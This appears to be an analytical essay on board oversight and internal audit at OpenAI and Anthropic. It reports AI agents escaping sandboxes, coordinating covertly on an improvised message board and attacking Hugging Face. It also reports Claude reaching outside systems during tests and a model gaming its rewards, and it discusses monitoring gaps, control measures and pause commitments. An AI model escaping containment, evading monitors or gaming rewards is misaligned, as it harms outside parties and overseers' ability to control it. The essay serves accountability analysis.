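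Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some directors in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner says the personnel department gave him an official warning for sharing it. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said that the company accused him of leaking other information but that its real motive was political. OpenAI replied that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with how he described its security.

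Five people told Reuters that employees had taken security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board, some of them before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. One concern was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain its models' weights.

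If the five are right, the concerns lasted so long even though directors had heard about them. Someone still had to make the company act. In August 2026, more than three years after the hack, an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security, according to one of Reuters' sources. OpenAI cites its recent actions as evidence that its security programme works.

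A graded finding could have helped by staying on record after the directors who first heard it left. Most of the directors who served in early 2023 had left by the end of that year. A new director who wasn't part of the earlier conversations could still ask why a high-graded finding from 2022 remained open. The register would also show whether the old board had ignored a concern or had investigated it and accepted the risk for good reasons. Reuters' sources don't establish which happened.

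Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools without anyone checking whether the changes were safe. An auditor could easily have checked for this gap by asking when each sandbox was last reviewed and reporting any with no recorded date. OpenAI says it now carries out such reviews regularly. It is unclear whether the board had heard about the gap before models broke out of a sandbox in July 2026.

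### The emails about monitoring

Two employees had warned about a closely related weakness months before that breakout. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that the two had emailed top executives to say OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw messages from the exchange, but they had only the employees' word that the company added no safeguards afterwards. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but also acknowledged "a need to move faster".

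There were other chances besides the emails to stop what followed. The sequence below draws on Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Not For Private Gain and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who is known to have been aware |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees warn that monitoring during tests is inadequate | Top executives |
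| May | AI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchange messages on an improvised message board | One team, which did not grasp what it meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and responders trace it to the message board | On-call staff, who decide that the tests need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents crash an internal server. Staff rebuild it, which happens to erase the message board, and resume the tests | The staff who repaired it |
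| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the review |

The last row shows the first time directors are publicly known to have been involved. That day, OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about any of the earlier failures.

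Altman is the only member of management on OpenAI's boards. Employees told the New York Times that he was not closely involved in security, and that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions. A warning could therefore have reached the executives who ran security without reaching a director. Nobody has said publicly whether Altman or any other director saw the emails.

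A graded audit finding would probably have changed what directors knew in this case. OpenAI later confirmed the gap the employees had identified, acknowledging that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning did not run on these tests. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails it already used in its products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. An auditor could have graded the gap critical and recommended that OpenAI run similar monitoring during tests. The executives' answer about the release schedule would then have counted as declining a recommendation, and the chief audit executive would have had to take the matter to the board if the risk exceeded what the company tolerates. The employees had no such duty, and the executives had no known obligation to pass the employees' emails on to the board.

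It is harder to say what the directors would have done, but Zico Kolter testified that they had delayed models before. Running extra monitors would also have cost less than a long delay. Of the warnings at OpenAI in 2026, this is the one where the directors' lack of knowledge is the most plausible explanation, though the only evidence that they didn't know is that nobody has said they did.

An audit finding would have been too slow a response to the alert of 27 June. The attack began 12 days later, and even a critical finding with a 30-day deadline would not have been due until 27 July. The on-call staff needed a rule that agents communicating across isolated tests must stop until someone senior approves a restart. An auditor could have helped earlier by asking what the rule was and reporting that nobody had written one.

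OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. According to CyberScoop, staff are to receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work will pause automatically if the problem is not resolved. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for two more hours until people intervened. If so, the automatic pause either was not yet in place for that run or did not work. Auditors could have found out which by staging a harmless escape and timing the response.

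The response to outsiders' warnings also depended on who received them. In September researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a fault that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, one of the researchers, told Frenkel and colleagues that the report languished in the official reporting programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI then fixed the fault. A severity grade on arrival should have got the report to the right engineers even if Wardle knew none of them.

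### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped.

California's complaint leaves open whether warning signs were ignored or missed, a difference that matters a great deal for a board. Its opening paragraphs use "OpenAI" for the company and the foundation together, and attribute the attack to an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. They do not mention directors or the Safety and Security Committee. Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing the two organisations for creating a public nuisance and for unfair business practices, so the state can win without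 showing what directors knew. Shareholders would have to show that if they accused directors of neglecting their duty of oversight.

The foundation's presence in the case is still awkward for the board. Taylor chairs both boards. Not For Private Gain reported that at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, he called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the foundation had its own safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe its oversight role. But the foundation's committee is the body that can halt a release, and California now wants to hold the foundation responsible for what went wrong in testing.

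Two of Bonta's allegations bear directly on internal audit. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and auditors routinely check whether practice matches policy. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, which would mean about two-thirds were not public. Losing control does not always mean a successful attack, and a company may need time to investigate before it publishes.

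Directors should have received the longer list of incidents. If they did, they knew far more than the public and can be asked what they did about it. If they received only the shorter list, they knew little more than the public did. A register recording each incident's severity, when it was discovered and when it was reported to the committee would show which list they had.

The documents that OpenAI has given California are unlikely to show whether safety warnings reached its board. Attorney General Rob Bonta describes them as public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. These would not normally show what managers told directors in private. His office also told the Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. If the lawsuit goes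 ahead, the state can ask a court to order the company to hand over board papers.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports. He added that the state had singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer has found. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* supports his point about the industry, noting that AI companies, including OpenAI, often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

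### The dismissed researchers' letter

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed at the start of October, addressed an open letter to its board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups, according to Financial Express. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to make sure people can still monitor how its most advanced models reason, and to let safety researchers talk freely with outside experts. They also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups.

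OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about the reasons. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had that access for recruiting work, opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.

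OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the investigators' evidence.

The evidence about what directors knew is better. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the researchers as saying they had dealt with outside groups "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (the top executives). They also wrote that directors had supported Balesni's work on monitoring. OpenAI's public reply did not address this point. If it is true, some directors knew about the concern before the dismissals. The letter had brought it to all the directors by 8 October.

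An auditor would have struggled to write an ordinary finding here, because a model whose reasoning is hard to read doesn't breach any criterion unless the company has promised to keep it readable. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they agreed monitoring this reasoning needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, but their statement included no minimum standard that an auditor could test. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support for the researchers' requests whether or not it meant it.

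A recorded risk acceptance would fit better. If engineers want to adopt a design that makes a model cheaper or more capable but harder to monitor, the board could require a named executive to justify the choice to the committee. Directors already seem to have known about the problem, so the benefit would be making someone decide. The board could also set a deadline for the written rules that the researchers requested.

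### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's directors could not have learned through any reporting line about an incident that nobody had detected. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to other organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic found out in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Three similar incidents had become known in July. In all four, an outside partner had built the test and mistakenly left it connected to the internet, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation.

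Anthropic began looking for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It published the first three quickly, on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, but it might have continued to miss them if OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. To be reasonably sure it had found every incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, or 2%, for closer review.

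Anthropic did act on other warnings. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company rolled a training run back three days in February after staff saw a model learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their normal jobs, which made this close to a good remediation plan.

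The plan did not cover evaluations, where the incidents happened. Anthropic wrote that its security work had missed them, "and third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had relied largely on one safeguard, setting up the test environment correctly, and had no adequate process for checking that the environment was sealed.

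Auditors could have found that gap without finding any incident. They would have asked who confirms, before each test, that a model without its usual safeguards cannot reach the internet, and requested the records for the last ten tests. Missing records would have justified a high or critical grade and a deadline before the next test, and the head of evaluations could plausibly have been responsible for the fix. Directors would have learned of the missing control months before anyone knew the consequences. This assumes that the auditors had included outside partners in their plan. Anthropic's own security staff overlooked them, and auditors might have too.

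Anthropic has now made most of these checks compulsory. Partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must commit to verifying that the environment is sealed before every evaluation and to monitoring tests as they run. Inside the company, new software blocks attempted escapes, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says it found no case in its recent internal tests of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside systems, though models used some faulty settings.

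Anthropic also disclosed that its automated monitors had flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A board could ask auditors to recheck a sample of the dismissed flags each quarter and report how many were real.

Anthropic did not say in its August account when it told the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust about any of this. Directors who read the company's website would have known by 30 July, and they may have heard earlier. The rule about promptly telling the board of serious breaches of Anthropic's policy may not have applied, because a partner's badly configured test may not count as a breach. The company promised to say more about its defences in its next Risk Report.

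## How does competition affect whether a finding is fixed?

A company with rivals has more to lose from delay, so it may leave a fault alone that it would otherwise have repaired. It can do this without denying that the fault exists. For example, OpenAI's executives reportedly answered a warning about monitoring by pointing to the release schedule, and the vice-president at the invented company refused repairs that would have delayed the next model by three weeks.

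### The price of a six-week delay

Suppose the auditors at the invented company find another fault, and repairing it would delay the next model by six weeks. If the company leaves it, there is a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost the company $20 billion and society $100 billion in all. The expected loss is therefore $400 million for the company and $2 billion for society.

With no close rival, each week of delay costs the company $50 million in postponed sales. A six-week repair therefore costs $300 million, less than the $400 million the company expects to lose by leaving the fault, so even a purely selfish company would make it. If a rival announces a similar model for the same month, customers who sign up with the rival may stay for years, and each week of delay costs $200 million. The same repair then costs $1.2 billion, which is three times the company's expected loss but still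 well below society's.

The company gains from the repair only if a week of delay costs less than about $67 million ($400 million divided by six). Society gains if it costs less than about $333 million. When the cost falls between those two amounts, an executive who looks only at profit will refuse a repair that the public would want. The range is probably wider, because much of what the company loses to its rival is not a loss to society, since the customers still get a similar model.

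Actual revenues give some idea of whether $200 million a week is realistic. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, put OpenAI's revenue at $6.7 billion for the three months to June 2026 and Anthropic's at more than $11.5 billion. That is roughly $515 million and $885 million a week. For a delay to cost $200 million a week, OpenAI would have to lose nearly two-fifths of its revenue, or Anthropic almost a quarter, which would require an important launch and a close rival.

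The rival may be making the same calculation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The invented numbers produce this dilemma if the rival has the same fault and the first company to launch gains the $900 million of extra business that the other loses. The table shows the invented company's expected result.

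| | Rival repairs first | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Company repairs first | −$300 million | −$1.2 billion |
| Company releases at once | +$500 million | −$400 million |

Releasing at once is better by $800 million in both columns. The rival reasons the same way, so both release at once and each expects to lose $400 million, although they could both have made the repair for $300 million.

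### What auditors can change

Auditors can correct managers' estimates of the risk. If managers put the chance of disaster at 0.5%, they would expect a loss of only $100 million and refuse the repair even without a rival. Without a rival, good evidence that the chance is nearer 2% would reverse that decision. With a rival, the chance would have to exceed 6% before the repair paid for itself, and no auditor could reliably tell 2% from 6%, so managers can choose whichever estimate suits the launch date.

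Auditors can do more about the length of the delay. If they report the fault five weeks before the model is otherwise ready, most of the repair can be done while engineers finish the model, and the launch slips by only one week. That costs $200 million, half the company's expected loss. At that rate, the repair is worth making if it delays the launch by less than two weeks, so a fault reported early may get fixed when one reported late would not, even if the late report made a better argument.

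They can also ask for a partial repair. Suppose one week's work would cost $200 million and cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 0.5%, reducing the company's expected loss by $300 million. Even a manager who refused the full repair should agree to this one. The remaining fault would stay on the register.

An audit can't change the rival's launch date or make the company pay for the $80 billion of harm that would fall on other people. It is better for auditors to show the board both the company's own expected loss and the harm to others than to compensate by exaggerating the danger to the company, because directors who noticed the exaggeration would have good reason to distrust the next grade. Directors can decide to count harm to the public, as the board of a public benefit corporation is supposed to, but an executive with a launch target may never give them that figure.

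### How often to audit

Finding a problem early requires an audit at the right time, which is hard when models change so quickly. Gomez and colleagues use data from the research group Epoch AI to put the interval between major releases at about 110 days, or just over three releases a year. About three major releases would therefore come out between yearly audits. A repair that takes 90 days would take up about four-fifths of the time between releases.

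Some intervals between releases are now shorter. According to the dates in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 48 days later. The two models belong to different product lines, so Fable did not replace Opus, but the same safety staff may well have had to work on both.

Gomez and colleagues compare four ways of timing audits. The second column below assumes 110 days between releases.

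| Timing | Releases between audits | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | About three | Staff can plan for it, and it is the usual interval for high-risk areas | Findings may be out of date for most of the year |
| Quarterly | About one | Less time for a fault to go unnoticed | Takes a lot of staff time, and is rare even in high-risk industries |
| After a trigger, such as an incident or an unexpected jump in ability | Depends on the trigger | Auditors can look at a new problem at once | Takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance |
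| Continuous, by software | None | Finds some faults almost immediately | Expensive to build, and someone has to check the software |

Frequent audits can delay repairs, because the people who answer the auditors' questions are often the ones who should be making the repairs. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own model assessments, when it required a full assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements. That schedule pushed its teams to run tests often when they could have been improving them, so in October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months.

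A triggered audit may still be too slow. A six-week audit followed by a 90-day repair takes 132 days, which is longer than the usual interval between releases. If the board sets deadlines only by date, a manager could meet every one and still release another faulty model in the meantime. For a critical finding, the deadline should be the next release or a fixed date, whichever comes first.

Boards can also schedule audits by counting back from the launch date. A six-week audit followed by six weeks of repairs takes 84 days, so with 110 days between releases, the audit has to start within 26 days of the previous launch. The next model may barely exist by then. Auditors could examine the release process and the security of the computers that will train the model, but they would have to test the finished model's behaviour later.

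Gomez and colleagues recommend yearly audits for structures that change slowly, more frequent audits for the risks that change most, and software checks for technical controls. Such software need not slow releases much. The block that the auditors recommended at the invented company would have delayed only the untested model.

The IIA requires auditors to reassess the company's risks at least once a year and recommends reviewing that assessment every quarter in fast-changing conditions. A rival's announcement would be a sensible reason to reassess sooner, because it gives managers a stronger motive to skip a test, even though it doesn't make the fault itself any worse.

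### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Competition can also change the criteria that auditors work from. Until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed to not training or deploying models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic removed the commitment in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February.

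Anthropic's main reason, also shown in the table of payoffs, was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher danger level could oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to stop, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Internal auditors would recognise this problem, because managers bargain hardest over the grade with the most expensive consequences. The usual remedy is to have someone independent decide the grade, but Anthropic made the consequences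 less severe instead.

The old commitment always had exceptions. The first version of the policy, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to press the American government to regulate.

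The current policy has some commitments that Anthropic will keep whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Others depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
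| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their reduction in risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to automate Anthropic's AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress. The table doesn't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. In such a race, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless, and the first would rarely apply in an industry where the leading companies are a few months apart.

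Anthropic would also need to know how good its competitors' safeguards are, and it admits that it will often lack this information. If each developer had to publish an independent audit of its safeguards, the others would find it harder to claim that they did not know whether the conditions for a delay had been met.

### OpenAI's clause and the problem of comparison

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

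Such clauses have a reasonable basis, since holding back a model may protect few people if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's. But Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve companies they studied measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. For example, one company might release a model because its rival's is nearly as dangerous, and the rival might then cite that model to justify its next one. Even if both comparisons were accurate, the total risk would rise without anyone having decided to accept it.

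Anthropic has taken some precautions against this. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose a high absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a comparison with its rivals to justify going ahead, it must explain how their models and safeguards compare with its own and what it has done to encourage regulation. This applies even if the comparison plays too small a part in the decision to require the board's approval.

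At the invented company, the vice-president might argue that a rival already sells a model just as good at hacking. Auditors could ask for the same tests on both models and check whether the rival has filters or customer checks that make its model harder to misuse. The argument would not justify leaving the faulty release system unfixed, because the company needs to know which version it is selling regardless of what its rivals do.

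### Was Anthropic right to change its policy?

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, at first disliked the new policy but became more favourable as they studied it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. A company in that position could keep a promise it did not expect to follow, use the escape clause and argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, or admit the constraint and offer something else. They prefer the third option. Anthropic offered the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, and it did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

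Williams and Freund's objections are still serious. The old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a convincing signal to governments that the danger was real. A company that reports a high risk and then justifies the release will attract less attention. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may copy the weaker commitment without the new reports. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

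Board approval of that kind would have taken little effort and would fit well with internal audit. Competition may be a good reason for the directors to reach a different decision, but it hardly justifies telling them about a decision only after it has been made.

The change removed a valuable audit criterion. Under the old policy, a release without the required safeguards would have been a clear finding, at least until Anthropic invoked its escape clause. Under the new policy, an auditor may only be able to check whether Anthropic described the risk honestly and followed its procedure for accepting it. Honest disclosure is better than a promise no one intends to keep, but it gives directors less to enforce.

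### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Two leading developers have nevertheless delayed work to their own disadvantage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Right after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had also stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and it reviewed each run before letting it resume.

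OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of the cost is permanent, because the expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. The delays also came at an awkward time because, as 刘 noted, investors were reportedly disappointed that OpenAI's revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's, and OpenAI's operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion in the second quarter.

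But by then OpenAI was dealing with a fault that had already done public damage. According to Axios, Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Before the attack, when an incident was only a possibility, executives kept to the schedule rather than accept a definite delay. The pause is good evidence that a company will stop for a fault that has just caused a scandal, but much weaker evidence that it would stop because an auditor predicted one.

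A written threshold also played a part. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Its internal rules then required stronger safeguards before development could resume (ARY News, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, 2026). This suggests that a company can keep to a rule with a fixed consequence even under commercial pressure, although the attack a few weeks earlier makes it hard to tell how much effect the rule had by itself.

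The pause probably cost OpenAI little in immediate sales. Altman said he still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. 刘 quotes some online commenters who suspected that companies might start to blame safety for training runs that had simply gone badly. An outsider could not have told whether that had happened here, but an auditor with access to the training records probably could.

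Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But he wants predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, and he thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls. His objection also applies to repairs, because a company that stops only when its leaders feel alarmed may not stop for a routine finding about version numbers.

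### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's decision is a better test, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of development, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic is using the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to such work and is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

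Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap. Tech Trenches reports that he also wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. If he is right, Anthropic has twice weakened its competitive position this year by being cautious.

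The effect on the whole field looks much smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the November delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay announcing the delay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), other developers are still working and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, which offsets some of the delay.

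The forecasters' estimate is about how fast the technology advances, and a repair can be worthwhile without changing that pace. If Anthropic's weights are much harder to steal in January than they were in November, the six weeks were useful even if every rival kept to its schedule. But the estimate is evidence against any claim that one company's delay gives society much more time to prepare.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. Outsiders never saw the original date and will not see training begin. Anthropic also decides when the security work is good enough, though Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. Tech Trenches still thinks the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

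A remediation plan would address much of this criticism. Anthropic could write down the conditions for starting training, have auditors confirm to the board that they have been met, and let an outside assessor publish whether they were. It could do the same for its new rule against using a frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training. Safety research is exempt from that rule, and Anthropic alone currently decides which research counts as safety research.

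### Could anyone make the first repair cheaper?

At the hypothetical company, the repair costs $800 million more than it saves. Anyone who wants the company to make the repair before its competitors do has to close that gap.

Customers and job candidates might give developers some incentive to fix findings. Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says he has sometimes seen the same with customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The mechanism also works only for practices that outsiders can see. A bank choosing a model can't reward a repair it doesn't know about, but it could ask for an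 auditor's statement that the developer has no overdue critical findings.

Insurance would make the risk more visible but would not necessarily close the gap. A fair premium for covering the company's possible $20 billion loss would be at least $400 million, and an insurer could reduce it after the repair. Executives would then face a bill instead of a remote possibility, but the saving would still be smaller than the $1.2 billion cost of delay. If the company were also legally liable for everyone else's losses and had to insure against them, the expected payout would rise to $2 billion and the repair would pay for itself. However, insurers would have as much trouble as auditors estimating the 2% chance of a loss. If an insurer charged the same premium with or without the repair, the company would have less incentive to make it, since it would no longer bear the loss.

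A stock market listing could make a developer more or less likely to fix a finding. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, and shareholders may lose patience if that happens. Yet its shares rose about 7% on the morning the six-week delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches. The rise suggests that the delay didn't alarm investors, but it doesn't show that they approved, because index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

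Shared standards could do the most to get findings fixed, because they change the rival's behaviour as well. If both companies in the example have to make the repair, neither loses customers to the other, and the cost falls from $1.2 billion to $300 million. More than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition this summer asking the American government to support a coordinated slowdown, ARY News reported. The signatories of the Accord have agreed to meet and set standards, but Amodei argues that only a law would make everyone comply. He wants companies to be required to test frontier models before training or releasing them, and regulators to be able to block those that are too dangerous. He also proposes that every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

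Companies would still have an incentive to break a common rule. In the example, a company that secretly skipped the repair while its rival complied would be $800 million better off. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching the company, the fine would have to exceed $1.6 billion to deter it, far above California's $1 million maximum per violation. Better auditing would raise the chance of detection, so a smaller fine would be enough.

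American rules would not bind Chinese developers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that Amodei still opposes a full stop, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, and therefore probably an international agreement. But most repairs take much less time. According to Mathur, Amodei estimates that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week repair would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, so American companies could make one together and stay ahead, but they could not make many in a row.
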